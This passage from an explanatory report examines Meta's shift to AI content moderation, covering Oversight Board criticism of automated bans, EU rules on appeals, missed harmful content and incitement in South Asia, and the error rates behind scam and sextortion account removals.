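The Board drew on more than 750 public comments and on complaints it had received over the years, according to the digital rights organisation SMEX. These come from people who are unhappy with Meta, so, like Repro Uncensored's cases, they are a poor basis for estimating an error rate. But they are well suited to finding faults in the process, which was the Board's purpose.

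Several of the Oversight Board's criticisms concern automation. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports the Board's concern that appeals can lack human oversight, even when Meta has disabled an old account with many followers. The Board also wanted Meta to give banned users more effective help and let them explain themselves in writing. According to InternetUA, it also criticised Meta Verified for promising round-the-clock support without giving banned users an effective way to regain access. That matches Austin's experience in Hamburg.

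The most useful idea was probably a dashboard showing users their violations, their options for appeal and AI's role in moderating their posts. It would help with the dispute over the five accounts reported in the New York Times, because the owners could check whether an automated system had made the decision. To settle the dispute, Meta would also have to show which generation of AI was involved.

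Meta welcomed the decision, stressed that the Board had upheld the ban and promised to review the suggestions. Meta may be under less pressure than usual to act on them. It has promised to respond publicly to recommendations the Board issues, but the Board made no formal ones here because this was a test case, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.

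### What regulators have done

The main regulatory action in 2026, a set of commitments that the European Commission made binding in November, will help users appeal moderation decisions. It came out of a case that began in April 2024 and was not a response to the AI plan. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (European Commission, 2025) records the October 2025 preliminary finding that Meta made it too hard to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions.

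Meta has to let users explain and document their appeals, and put its form for reporting illegal content within two clicks. Reaching the form has taken 11 to 20 clicks until now, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta will also fill in some details automatically and remove "emotionally manipulative language", such as prompts urging people to consult a lawyer first.

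These changes could worsen Meta's staffing problem in the short run. A two-click form will attract more reports, including careless ones, while Meta is trying to reduce human review further. If Meta handles the extra reports with AI alone, a person may be no more likely to read what users submit, even though the form is better.

The European Commission is still investigating Meta over deceptive advertisements and disinformation, the visibility of political content and a tool for monitoring elections, but not over the replacement of reviewers. InternetUA reports that Germany's DSA coordinator received more than 2,000 complaints and opened 26 proceedings in 2025, before Meta announced its plan. The complaints were most often about restrictions on accounts and services without adequate reasons.

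### Harmful posts that stay up

A user who loses an account knows it and may complain, but people rarely hear about violations that Meta misses. News coverage therefore makes it seem that nearly all the AI's mistakes are wrong removals.

According to Meta's own figures, Facebook users saw slightly less content that broke the nudity rule in the first half of 2026, but users of both Facebook and Instagram saw more violent and graphic content. Neither change is strong evidence about the AI's effect, because world events and a new way of measuring may also have affected the figures.

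Harrison Dupré summarises more specific evidence of missed violations from Futurism, which found that Meta failed to remove AI-generated videos of physical child abuse and of the sexual abuse of girls and young women, even after users reported them. These failures are more worrying than violations nobody has noticed, because a report is supposed to prompt a closer look. It is unclear whether a person, an older tool or one of the new systems handled the reports.

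Some of the increase in harmful content has a cause other than the AI plan. eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) reports a watchdog's finding that violent threats against US lawmakers on Facebook rose sharply after Meta loosened its moderation policies in 2025. Meta made those changes more than a year before it announced the AI plan, so a comparison of Facebook in 2026 with Facebook in 2024 measures both changes at once. Even an AI that applies Meta's rules perfectly will leave up threatening or hateful posts that the rules allow.

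### Regions where past failures preceded violence

Users face the greatest risk in countries where hatred on Facebook has preceded mass violence. The Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil-society groups, argues in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that Meta is weakening its safety teams without having learned from those cases.

More than 700,000 Rohingya fled Myanmar in 2017 amid extreme hatred online, and the UN later found that Facebook had played a "determining role" in spreading that hatred. In Sri Lanka, anti-Muslim propaganda circulated on Facebook before and during riots in 2018 that reportedly killed three people, injured 20 and destroyed 232 homes. Meta later apologised. A consultancy it hired found that only two people had been reviewing content for the company in Sinhala, the language of most of the incitement.

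The Sri Lankan case can support arguments for or against Meta's plan. It gives reason to worry about further cuts because it shows what happens when a company has too few people who understand a language. But two reviewers could never have kept up with a country in crisis, and a model that reads Sinhala reasonably well could check every post at any hour. Meta's claim that its new systems cover the languages of 98% of internet users is a serious response to the concern about language coverage, though the remaining 2% would still be more than 100 million people.

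Better language coverage would not have prevented every past failure. In 2024, investigators submitted 22 ads containing anti-Muslim abuse and incitement in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English. Meta approved 14, and three more after minor changes that did not remove the incitement. English and Hindi are among the world's most widely spoken languages, so a lack of coverage is an unlikely explanation for approving ads in those two. Meta's review process either missed the ads' meaning or did not act on it.

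APC also describes failures unrelated to detection. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had been reluctant to apply its hate speech rules to several politicians from India's ruling party. AI would not solve this if managers could still exempt powerful people from its decisions. It might make favouritism harder to hide if Meta recorded each time an employee overruled the system, but easier to hide if the favouritism were written into the AI's instructions.

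These cases all predate the new systems, so APC's argument is a warning rather than evidence that the systems have caused harm. The employees' complaints about languages other than English make the warning more credible. It also deserves attention because riots can develop within days, while Meta now publishes its enforcement data twice a year. If the AI failed to recognise a new slur or rumour in Sinhala, local people would probably notice long before the failure appeared in Meta's data. Meta would need staff who could understand their warnings and act on them.

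### Scams and sextortion

The best evidence that users have benefited concerns scams. Meta reported in March that its fake-shop detector had cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Meta also removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025. Of the scam ads it removed that year, it took down 92% before anyone reported them. These larger totals are less informative because most of that work preceded the new systems. The 92% also excludes scam ads that Meta never found, so it could stay high while many people lost money.

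On 4 December 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it had worked with law enforcement to remove more than 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months. Sextortion is blackmail that threatens to publish a victim's sexual images, and it can do terrible harm. If most of these accounts belonged to blackmailers, removing them protected many people.

Meta treated about 20,000 accounts a day as suspected sexual blackmailers, and some of those suspicions may have been wrong. If Meta was right 99% of the time, it wrongly treated about 18,000 accounts this way in total. At 91%, roughly its overall precision for removals on Facebook, the number would be about 162,000. Its actual accuracy may be higher than both figures, since an account that sends the same threat to dozens of strangers is fairly easy to recognise.

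Even 18,000 mistakes might be acceptable, because a missed blackmailer can hurt many victims. But the users wrongly accused would be in much the same position as Rodney, locked out under an accusation that is humiliating to explain. Meta can justify acting on weaker suspicion if an innocent user can reach a person and get the account back within a day or two, but much less easily if the only reply is another automated refusal.
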